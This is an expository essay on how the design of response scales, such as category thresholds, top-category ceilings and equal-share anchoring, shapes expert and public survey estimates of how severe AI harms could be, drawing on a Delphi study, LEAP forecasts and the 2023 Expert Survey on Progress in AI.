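# How response scales distort survey judgments of how bad AI outcomes could be

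## What a severity question asks and how people arrive at an answer

Surveys regularly ask artificial intelligence (AI) specialists, forecasters and the general public how much harm AI could do. Policymakers and journalists use the answers to argue about which risks deserve attention first. Many of these questions are about severity, meaning how bad an outcome would be if it happened, rather than how likely it is. Respondents answer on a response scale, which is the set of answers the question allows, with its end points, divisions, labels and examples. Because of the scale, two people can give different answers even if they agree completely about an outcome, or the same answer even if they disagree.

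A virus designed with the help of AI that kills five million people would be catastrophic under one study's definition but not under another's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Their 272 experts rated AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The virus would score a 5, since "catastrophic" begins above one million deaths. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, 160 times as many as the virus causes.

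Saeri and colleagues point to this difference when they compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments. Their panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, while the tournament figures ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The definitions probably explain some of that gap, but the respondents also differed, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

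### Severity, probability, expected harm and concern

People use the word "risk" for at least four things: severity, probability, expected harm, and concern. Probability is the chance that the outcome happens within some stated period. Expected harm is probability times severity, summed over the outcomes if several are possible. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks in roughly this way. Concern is how much an outcome worries someone, or how much they think it should, and it has no formula.

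Suppose scenario A has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people and scenario B has a 0.1% chance of killing one million. A is 500 times as probable, and B is 1,000 times as severe. The expected harm is 500 deaths for A and 1,000 for B, so B is twice as bad by that measure. People may still differ in which scenario concerns them more, since one person may worry about A because it could so easily happen and another about B because of its size.

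Many surveys about AI harm report how concerned people are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, conducted that October with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,345 were shown eleven scenarios and rated how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian control of populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. A powerful AI system whose wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe comes only seventh in the paper's chart, which runs from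 the most to the least extreme concern.

This ranking would be very odd if it reflected severity alone, because AI researchers would have to think deepfakes worse than engineered viruses and worse than an event described in the questionnaire itself as a catastrophe. It is unremarkable as a ranking by probability, since deepfakes were already circulating in 2023. Most respondents presumably mixed the two in different proportions, but the data cannot confirm this. Grace and colleagues concede that a scenario might seem "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and that their results give no way to separate these. Their questions on long-run outcomes and extinction did ask for probabilities. The word "deserved" adds another ambiguity, because someone might think a grave problem deserves less concern if nothing can be done about it.

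Saeri and colleagues also asked their whole panel which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 on that question and 20th by mean severity. Some of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only within their own fields but picked their top concerns from the full list. Each expert also divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, and the mean weights each level by the probability it received, so it is a rough measure of expected harm rather than of severity alone.

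Polls of the American public have the same ambiguity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This question measures concern, and its wording more or less fixes the severity, so the answers reveal little about how bad respondents expect AI's effects to be. Two respondents who both put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly give different answers, one "very concerned" because the outcome is so terrible and the other "not so concerned" because the chance is so small. Another question in the poll came closer to measuring expected harm, with 53% thinking that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% the reverse. But it didn't measure how much more harm than good they expected, so someone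 who expects a slight nuisance and someone who expects ruin would give the same answer. YouGov (2026) offered graded answers in the spring, and 24% said that AI's effects on society would be "very negative", but the poll didn't define how bad "very" is.

A Politico poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's asked about the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The destruction of humanity has no degrees of severity, so in principle only its probability can vary, but only "almost certain" is a probability word. One person might well call a 5% chance of extinction a significant risk, given the stakes, while another might keep that word for a 50% chance.

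Polls suggest that concern is a poor stand-in for expected harm, even a loose one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI among their two top issues. Political priority is only one form of concern, but a likely extinction ought to dominate any ranking by expected harm. In a YouGov survey on technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race. Concern does not follow the rules of probability either. In an earlier YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction from several single causes, including AI, even though extinction from AI cannot be more probable than extinction from any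 cause at all. Concern can also change while the severity of the outcome stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 and has barely changed among conservatives.

Researchers can avoid much of this by asking about probability and severity separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison that did this, in which US voters rated society-wide AI risks as both more likely and more impactful than AI experts did. A single question about concern could not have shown that the two groups differed on both.

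### Forming a judgment and putting it on the scale

Even a question about severity alone measures a person's belief only indirectly. A common account in psychology divides answering into two stages. First the person recalls what they know, pictures the outcome and judges how bad it would be. Then they turn that judgment into a mark on the scale, following a rule that psychologists call the response function. If *j* is the judgment and *f* the response function, the answer is *f*(*j*). When a researcher changes the scale and the answers change, *j* may have changed, or *f*, or both, but the person's belief has changed only if *j* has.

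In the virus example, *j* stays the same. An expert can hold the same view of five million deaths under either definition, and the label changes because the rule for applying it changed. The second stage can also fail. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems themselves among their 24 risks, but their scale had no column for it, so they told experts to use the one for human and civil rights and adjust where appropriate. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than any view of the risk's importance. The team left those ratings out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a verdict on the risk.

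A scale may also affect the first stage. For example, an expert who has thought of false information as a nuisance might read a scale that describes harms of up to a million deaths, and consider for the first time how a deepfake could start a war. The expert's higher rating would then reflect a new and possibly better belief, so a shift in *j* is not necessarily an error. Seeing a number beforehand can also pull an answer towards that number. Psychologists call this anchoring, and they disagree about which stage it affects.

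That disagreement has a long history in consumer research, where people rate an average product lower after seeing several good ones. In *Contrast Effects in Consumer Judgments*, Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) asked whether such effects come from changes in mental representations or in the anchoring of rating scales. One way to tell these apart is to check whether context changes the order of the ratings. A response function that keeps judgments in order can change the distance between two items but cannot reverse their order, so if a change of context reverses it, the judgments themselves must have changed. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* cites experiments on similarity and attractiveness, none of them from AI surveys, that produced such reversals, and concludes that context does alter people's perception of the items in some circumstances.

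Another check is to follow the altered scale with a question that is the same for everyone, such as an estimate of the number of deaths. If two groups differ on the first question but agree on the second, the scale has probably changed only the response function. In a more modest check, Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft of the scale, then adjusted its thresholds. This method is good for catching misreadings, but it cannot measure how far a scale shifts the answers.

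### What arithmetic the answers allow

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in 1946. Three of his types matter here, and the 2023 expert survey includes an example of each. In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the main forms of answer as multiple choice along a single axis, future years, and probabilities.

The concern ratings form an ordinal scale, which ranks levels of concern but doesn't measure the distances between them. The gap between "substantial" and "extreme" need not equal the gap between "none" and "a little". Researchers can report the share of people at or above a level, as with the 86% for false information, and they can find the median, but an average depends on the numbers they assign to the answers. Suppose 40% of respondents feel extreme concern about scenario X and the rest feel none, while everyone feels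 substantial concern about scenario Y. If researchers score the four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, Y has the higher average, 2 to 1.2. If they score them 0, 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, X has the higher average, 4 to 2. The median answers are "none" for X and "substantial" for Y under both scorings.

Calendar years form an interval scale, which means that equal steps are equal amounts but the zero point is arbitrary. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date of 2060. That difference is meaningful, and so is an average of several dates, but the ratio of 2060 to 2047 is not.

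On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios are meaningful. The survey's example is probability, where a 10% chance is twice a 5% chance. Death tolls, sums of money and waiting times work the same way, which is why Grace and colleagues can call a forecast of 34 years twice as distant as one of 17.

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so both must be measured on a ratio scale. Severity levels numbered 1 to 5 are not a ratio scale. If they were multiplied anyway, a 50% chance of "negligible" harm (0.5 × 1) would tie with a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm (0.1 × 5), although under the Delphi study's threshold for deaths the second amounts to more than 100,000 expected deaths and the first to almost none. Averaging level numbers causes a similar problem. On the Delphi panel, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between AI developers both averaged 3.49,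 yet the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, the extra deaths expected from those five percentage points could easily outnumber those from the differences at lower levels that made the averages equal.

### From one death to eight billion

The number of deaths is the most convenient ratio scale for severity. It can run from one to about eight billion, roughly everyone alive, a range of about 9.9 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

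Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by severity, from harm to individuals up to extinction. They call a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, including people who survive. One of their historical comparisons is the 1918 influenza pandemic.

| Deaths | Orders of magnitude above one death | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "Substantial" harm begins for Saeri and colleagues |
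| 100 | 2 | About where their "severe" level begins |
| 1 million | 6 | Their "catastrophic" level begins |
| 50–100 million | 7.7–8 | The 1918 influenza pandemic, as given by Grey and Segerie |
| 800 million | 8.9 | Catastrophe begins in the forecasting tournament of Karger and colleagues |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | Everyone alive |

If the range were drawn as a line eight metres long, with equal lengths for equal numbers of deaths, one million deaths would be one millimetre from the start. The virus from the opening example would be at five millimetres and the 1918 pandemic at five to ten centimetres. All AI accidents to date would be too close to zero to see.

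Many of the harms in AI surveys have no death toll, so somebody has to decide where they belong in this range. Saeri and colleagues placed a lasting authoritarian takeover at the same level as one million deaths, but they acknowledge that it might belong nearer to 100 million. Both figures are a 5 on their scale, although one is 100 times the other.

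## Scales with a highest category, and where "catastrophic" begins

Saeri and colleagues use a five-level severity scale that is bounded, meaning it has a highest possible answer. Level 5, the top category, covers every outcome above a minimum severity. Other AI surveys ask for the probability of passing a single threshold, which is effectively a two-category scale. Results from both kinds of survey depend heavily on where the top category begins, and researchers have put that point anywhere from 50 deaths to hundreds of millions.

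### Ceiling effects

The familiar problem with bounded scales is the ceiling effect, in which answers pile up at the highest option. If half a class gets full marks on an easy test, the teacher can't tell which of them is best, and their marks can't rise next year even if they all improve. If *x* is the answer someone would give on an unlimited scale and *c* is the highest option, the recorded answer is the smaller of the two, min(*x*, *c*). This cap makes the average too low and the answers look more alike than the opinions behind them.

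A ceiling probably affected the part of the Delphi study in which Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable seven groups were to each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and affected members of the public received medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but on only 14% of those with a median in the middle of the scale, and the team concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but the test for consensus was also easier to pass at the top. It required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. When the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5s because nobody can answer higher, whereas a median of 3 allows answers to spread out on both sides. Experts who disagreed about how extreme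 the public's vulnerability was would also have appeared to agree, because they would all have answered 5.

The severity ratings don't cluster in the top category in this way. Even for dangerous AI capabilities, the top-ranked risk, the experts gave level 5 an average of only 21.5%. But a top category can lose information even when few ratings fall in it, if the outcomes it covers differ enormously, as they do here.

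### How the Delphi study worked

The team recruited its 272 experts through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public form. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. The 24 risks, which ranged from toxic content to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, came from an existing taxonomy compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

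The first round took place in September 2025, and the experts could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the levels of severity according to how likely they thought each was by September 2030, under two scenarios. This format also distorts answers, by pulling them towards equal shares. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

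A rubric described each level in ten areas of harm. Five are fairly tangible: deaths and injuries, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment, and the erosion of rights, democratic norms and privacy. The table paraphrases the rubric for four of the ten areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
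|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations, such as slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
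| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Democracy collapses globally, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent | Total surveillance state, or privacy lost worldwide |

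The headline finding, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, comes from the business-as-usual scenario. In that scenario, the chance was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between AI developers, and 12.8% for false information. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

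Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could too, since the 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. They also warn against reading the headline result as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because they didn't ask about that. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they could only occur together. The team notes that the risks do overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

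The panel may have leaned towards high numbers. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than their colleagues do. The panellists were also specialists in the risks they rated and had no proven record as forecasters.

### Two million deaths or two billion

For deaths, level 5 runs from one million to about eight billion, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Suppose an expert gives both cyberattacks and engineered pandemics a 20% chance of catastrophe, but thinks a catastrophic cyberattack would kill two million people and a catastrophic pandemic two billion. If the expert also divides the other 80 percentage points the same way for both, the two risks get the same rating. Yet the expected deaths from catastrophe are 0.2 × 2 million = 400,000 for the cyberattack and 0.2 × 2 billion = 400 million for the pandemic.

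The ratings can even put risks in the wrong order. If the expert gave the pandemic a 1% chance instead of 20%, it would seem on this scale to be a much smaller problem than the cyberattack, even though its expected deaths would be 20 million, 50 times the cyberattack's.

Expected deaths are the sum of *p*ₖ*m*ₖ over the five levels, where *p*ₖ is the probability of level *k* and *m*ₖ is the average number of deaths for outcomes in that level. The Delphi experts gave their *p*ₖ but not their *m*ₖ. The missing average matters relatively little for level 4, which runs from roughly 100 deaths to one million. That range is about as wide as level 5 in orders of magnitude, but *m*₄ can't exceed a million. For level 5, *m*₅ could be anything from one million to eight billion. If the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities referred entirely to deaths, the expected toll would be between 215,000 and 1.7 billion.

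A wide top category can also hide the benefits of a policy. Better vaccines might cut deaths in the pandemic from two billion to two million without changing its rating. Saeri and colleagues found that pragmatic mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but those figures leave out any reduction within level 5. They also note that risks that start higher on the scale have more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is especially easy to mitigate.

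One panellist, thinking of trade wars and the cost of the war in Ukraine, wrote that "we may need a higher category of impact than catastrophic". A level 6 starting at 100 million deaths would separate the cyberattack from the pandemic, but would still cover nearly two orders of magnitude. Researchers can avoid the problem more thoroughly by asking respondents for an exceedance curve, which gives the probability of passing each of several levels of harm.

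Some of the lower levels are also already too low to use. Level 1 allows at most $10,000 of financial loss, but the experts were considering losses across the whole world over five years. One panellist observed that a single lawyer who files an AI-generated brief with invented citations could cost that much. Another calculated that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work at $50,000 each would take the damage past $1 million, the top of level 2. Experts who applied the rubric literally to risks like these could use only three of the five levels.

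### Other ways to reach level 5

An outcome can reach level 5 without killing anyone, because reaching it in any one of the ten areas is enough. The team acknowledges that experts may have pictured different routes to the same level, or concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The number of routes also affects the probability of reaching level 5. If each of the ten areas had an independent 2% chance of reaching it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice, harms tend to occur together, which would lower the figure, but not below the probability of the most likely route.

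Some of the rubric's criteria for the same level require much less harm than others. Its example of catastrophic infrastructure damage is several countries without power, and a few hours' blackout in two neighbouring countries would literally fit that description. Level 4 includes both a breach exposing the data of just over a million people and an event that kills 900,000.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for level 5 at $10 billion, but testers of the draft found this too low, and estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. They knew about the gap but decided that the extra precision of a sixth level did not justify the added demand on the experts.

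Many economic harms could plausibly fall in the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. One panellist asked which category to choose for such a loss. Others presumably rounded up or down, and any who rounded up raised the reported probability of catastrophe. The team did not give a random half of the panel the old threshold, so the new threshold's effect on the results is unknown.

The period also caused confusion. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all set the threshold for catastrophe at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. The comments are anonymous, so they may all come from one person. But the arithmetic is reasonable for a question about total harm by 2030, and it sets a threshold that surprisingly ordinary losses could reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026),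 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, a rate that would produce slightly over $100 billion in five years. AI is responsible for only some of those losses, but an expert who expected both the losses and AI's share of them to grow could put a high probability on level 5 without imagining a disaster.

It also matters whether the losses are gross or net. A panellist pointed out that if one million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in earnings. That counts as a catastrophe under the rubric, even if society as a whole became richer. This makes the results under pragmatic mitigations hard to compare. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for dangerous capabilities and 11% for inequality and unemployment, but some may have had a pandemic in mind for the first and job losses for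 the second.

### The price of a death

When a threshold can be met by either a number of deaths or a number of dollars, dividing the dollars by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate. The Delphi study's catastrophic level is 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The original threshold of $10 billion would have implied $10,000 per death.

The rate is different lower down the same scale. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. Keeping that rate at level 5 would have required a financial threshold of $1 trillion. With the threshold at $100 billion, it is comparatively easy to reach the top category through financial losses. Nobody on the team proposed valuing a life at $100,000, and a designer may have good practical reasons for choosing round numbers, so the exchange rate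 is useful mainly for showing which threshold is easier to meet.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

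The implied rate is $2 billion per death, 20,000 times the rate in the Delphi study. A single airliner crash could pass the death threshold, while a purely financial event would have to be one of the costliest disasters in history to qualify. An accident that killed 49 people and cost $99 billion would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute calls its outcome a "major harm event" rather than a catastrophe, which seems fair because it could begin at 50 deaths.

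Saeri and colleagues also cite a question from the forecasting website Metaculus with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which equates one death with $200 million. Other researchers have avoided setting an exchange rate by counting only deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might help people make bioweapons. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

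| Outcome in question | Deaths | Money | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Biorisk study, human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 | None | None |
| Delphi study, catastrophic harm | Over 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Over 10% of people, about 800 million | None | None |

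### The same panel at two thresholds

The last row of the table comes from another question in the same wave of LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size in two futures. If progress is slow and AI is a capable assistant to human workers, the experts' median estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

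For 2050, the same group of experts put the probability of a major harm event at 62% and that of a global catastrophe at between 1% and 5%, depending on the scenario. The death threshold for the catastrophe is about 16 million times that for the major harm event. This is better evidence about thresholds than a comparison between the Delphi study and a forecasting tournament, because the same experts answered both questions. The test is imperfect because only the catastrophe question specified how fast AI would progress.

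Which group gives the higher probabilities may also depend on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but at LEAP's low threshold, the superforecasters' median was higher. A reader who saw only that question might conclude that superforecasters are the more worried group.

Thresholds alone don't explain the difference between the LEAP and Delphi estimates. LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurred, a median 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although the financial threshold was the same and the death threshold was 20,000 times as high, which should have made their figure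 lower. One likely reason it was higher is that LEAP asked about an event, whereas the Delphi experts could add up many small losses or count damage to democracy and privacy. The Delphi panel may also have been more pessimistic.

LEAP also gives some idea of what might be inside the Delphi study's top category. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to provoke protective measures before 10% of humanity had died. If they are right, most of the probability in level 5 belongs near its lower end. The upper end would still matter. Even the 0.08% chance by 2030 in the slow scenario, multiplied by 800 million deaths, gives 640,000 expected deaths, about three times the 215,000 from a 21.5% chance of exactly one million deaths. Combining two panels this way is crude, but it shows how a probability too small to notice in a rating can account for more expected deaths than the rest of the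 category.

Most readers never see the thresholds. On the Delphi team's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the first takeaway gives the 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" for 18 risks, and the definition comes further down. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, mentions a million deaths in its summary but not $100 billion in losses. Its headline says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the study's figure of about 20% was an average probability of catastrophic harm from such capabilities. That average could result from every expert giving a 20% chance, or from one in five being certain of a catastrophe and the rest giving it no chance.

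### "Extremely bad" outcomes and outcomes worse than extinction

Some surveys give an extreme example of the top category and leave respondents to decide where the category begins. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, all respondents gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Extinction is the largest possible death toll, so it marks the top of the category but gives little idea of where it starts. One researcher might include a war that kills 100 million people, while another might include only extinction.

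AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, lists this as one of the survey's main limitations. A second set of questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in three versions given to random groups of respondents. The researchers chose the broader wording to include any future that would effectively be the end of humanity. The median answers to all four questions were 5% or 10%. It is unclear how much of that probability belongs to literal extinction, but AI Impacts suspects the share is low because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The medians support a claim about extinction or something comparably terrible, and a journalist who shortens this to "risk of extinction" may be describing an outcome that many respondents did not have in mind.

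Widening the category of outcomes can make groups that disagree look much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 participants who disagreed about the dangers of AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 167 to 1. When the question covered a broader set of severe outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40% and 30%. The longer period could account for much of the change, so this is only suggestive. Still, how far apart the groups appear depends heavily on which question is reported.

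Extinction is the upper limit for a count of deaths, but not necessarily for badness. Some philosophers hold that it is far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. On that view, going from 99% of humanity killed to everyone killed is worse than going from no deaths to 99%, although it adds only 80 million deaths. Others argue that some futures would be worse than extinction, such as permanent totalitarian rule or suffering on an unprecedented scale. A Delphi panellist thought that AI systems themselves almost certainly cannot suffer, but that if they could, their suffering might exceed that of all factory farming in history by many orders of magnitude.

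A respondent who holds such views can't express them on a scale that ends with extinction. In the 2023 survey, someone who feared permanent mass suffering more than extinction would have had to count both as "extremely bad". Raising the upper limit wouldn't fully solve this, because people disagree about which outcomes are worse as well as by how much. A researcher who ranked permanent totalitarian rule above or below extinction would be answering a moral question for the respondents.

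### The case for bounded scales

Researchers still have good reasons for using bounded scales, the most obvious being speed. The Delphi experts rated each risk in their field under two scenarios, then judged how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors were and how much responsibility each group had. Asking for a full range of death tolls and financial losses every time would have made a long survey much longer, and fewer people might have finished it.

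A fixed scale also makes it easier to follow opinions over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts of AI's overall impact from the first and eighth waves of LEAP, using levels such as "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". Between the waves, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original forecast. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The scale measures overall impact, not harm, but a fixed severity scale would have the same advantage. Even if the levels are badly spaced, a change in the same people's answers is informative as long as they keep interpreting the labels the same way.

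For some harms, there is little alternative to a rating scale. Measuring the loss of democratic norms in deaths or dollars would require assumptions more doubtful than any rating, and a survey restricted to countable harms would leave out much of what worries people about AI. To cover all ten areas, Saeri and colleagues accepted that their levels might not match across them. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better set of levels.

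A coarse answer may also be the most honest one an expert can give. An expert might have good reason to think that an AI-assisted pandemic could kill more than a million people, but no idea whether the toll would be two million or two billion. If the survey asked for a number, the expert would give one, and readers might trust it more than the expert does.

Some decisions don't need the extra detail. Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action. A regulator who accepts that estimate has reason to act whether the toll is two million or two billion. The difference matters when the regulator has 18 such risks and can't deal with all of them at once.

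## Dividing 100 per cent among severity categories

The Delphi panel and the AI researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI both answered by dividing 100% among five categories of outcome. This lets people express uncertainty instead of picking a single level of harm. But the number of categories can influence the answers. Someone with no idea how likely each category is might give each one 20%, and someone with a vague idea might start from 20% and adjust too little.

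Psychologists call an equal split of probability among the categories the ignorance prior. Each of *n* categories gets 1/*n*, so the share changes whenever a researcher adds or removes a category. People's probability judgments tend to change with it, which is called partition dependence. If a survey asks whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2030, yes or no, a respondent who knows nothing about AI might give "yes" 50%. If the survey instead lists five levels of harm, with more than a million deaths as the highest, the same respondent might give that level 20%.

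Equal shares are sometimes sensible. If ten strangers enter a competition, 10% is a fair estimate of each one's chance of winning. Levels of severity are different, because the researcher decides how many there are. Saeri and colleagues could have used four levels or seven without changing the actual danger.

### A pull towards equal shares

A simple model treats the answer as a weighted average of the equal share and the person's own view. Let *p* be the probability the person would give after careful thought, and let *w*, a number from 0 to 1, be the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Then:

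reported probability = *w*(1/*n*) + (1 − *w*)*p*

Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and *w* is 0.2. With five categories, the answer is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. With two categories, it is 11.6%. The pull can also lower an answer. With five categories, a respondent who thought catastrophe 60% likely would report 52%. The pull distorts very small probabilities the most in relative terms. With five categories, 0.1% becomes 4.1%. This is a serious problem for severity surveys because the worst outcomes are often the least likely.

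One explanation for the pull is that people start from equal shares and stop adjusting too soon. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) offers another. It proposes that people have no direct access to exact probabilities, so they imagine possible cases and judge a probability by how many of those cases include the outcome. Someone who imagines only five futures, none of them catastrophic, shouldn't conclude that catastrophe is impossible.

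Counting of this kind leads to the same formula if the count for every category starts slightly above zero. Suppose each count starts at *b*, and the person then imagines *N* cases, *k* of which fall in a given category. The person's answer for that category is (*k* + *b*)/(*N* + *nb*), which is the weighted average above with *p* = *k*/*N* and *w* = *nb*/(*N* + *nb*). The pull toward an equal split gets weaker as people imagine more cases and stronger as the researcher adds categories.

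### Evidence from psychology

The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested partition dependence in 2003 by rewording questions. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, it will or it won't. Asking whether next week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The event is the same, but the ignorance prior is 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second.

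Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the original results. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of participants answered 1/*n* when the wording suggested *n* possibilities, compared with 19% when it suggested two. The *n*-possibility wording might just have lowered people's answers, so Fox and Rottenstreich also asked how likely it was that the week's warmest day would be a weekday. Thinking of seven days gives a prior of 5/7, which is more than 1/2, and the mean answer was higher under that wording, at 72% against 61%. The effect persisted when participants had relevant information. After they read part of a recommendation letter, their median estimate of an applicant's chance of a job was 40% under one wording and 23% under the other. The effect also appeared in a choice that involved no numerical estimate, where 23% of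 one group and 11% of the other preferred a gamble on a stock to a sure reward.

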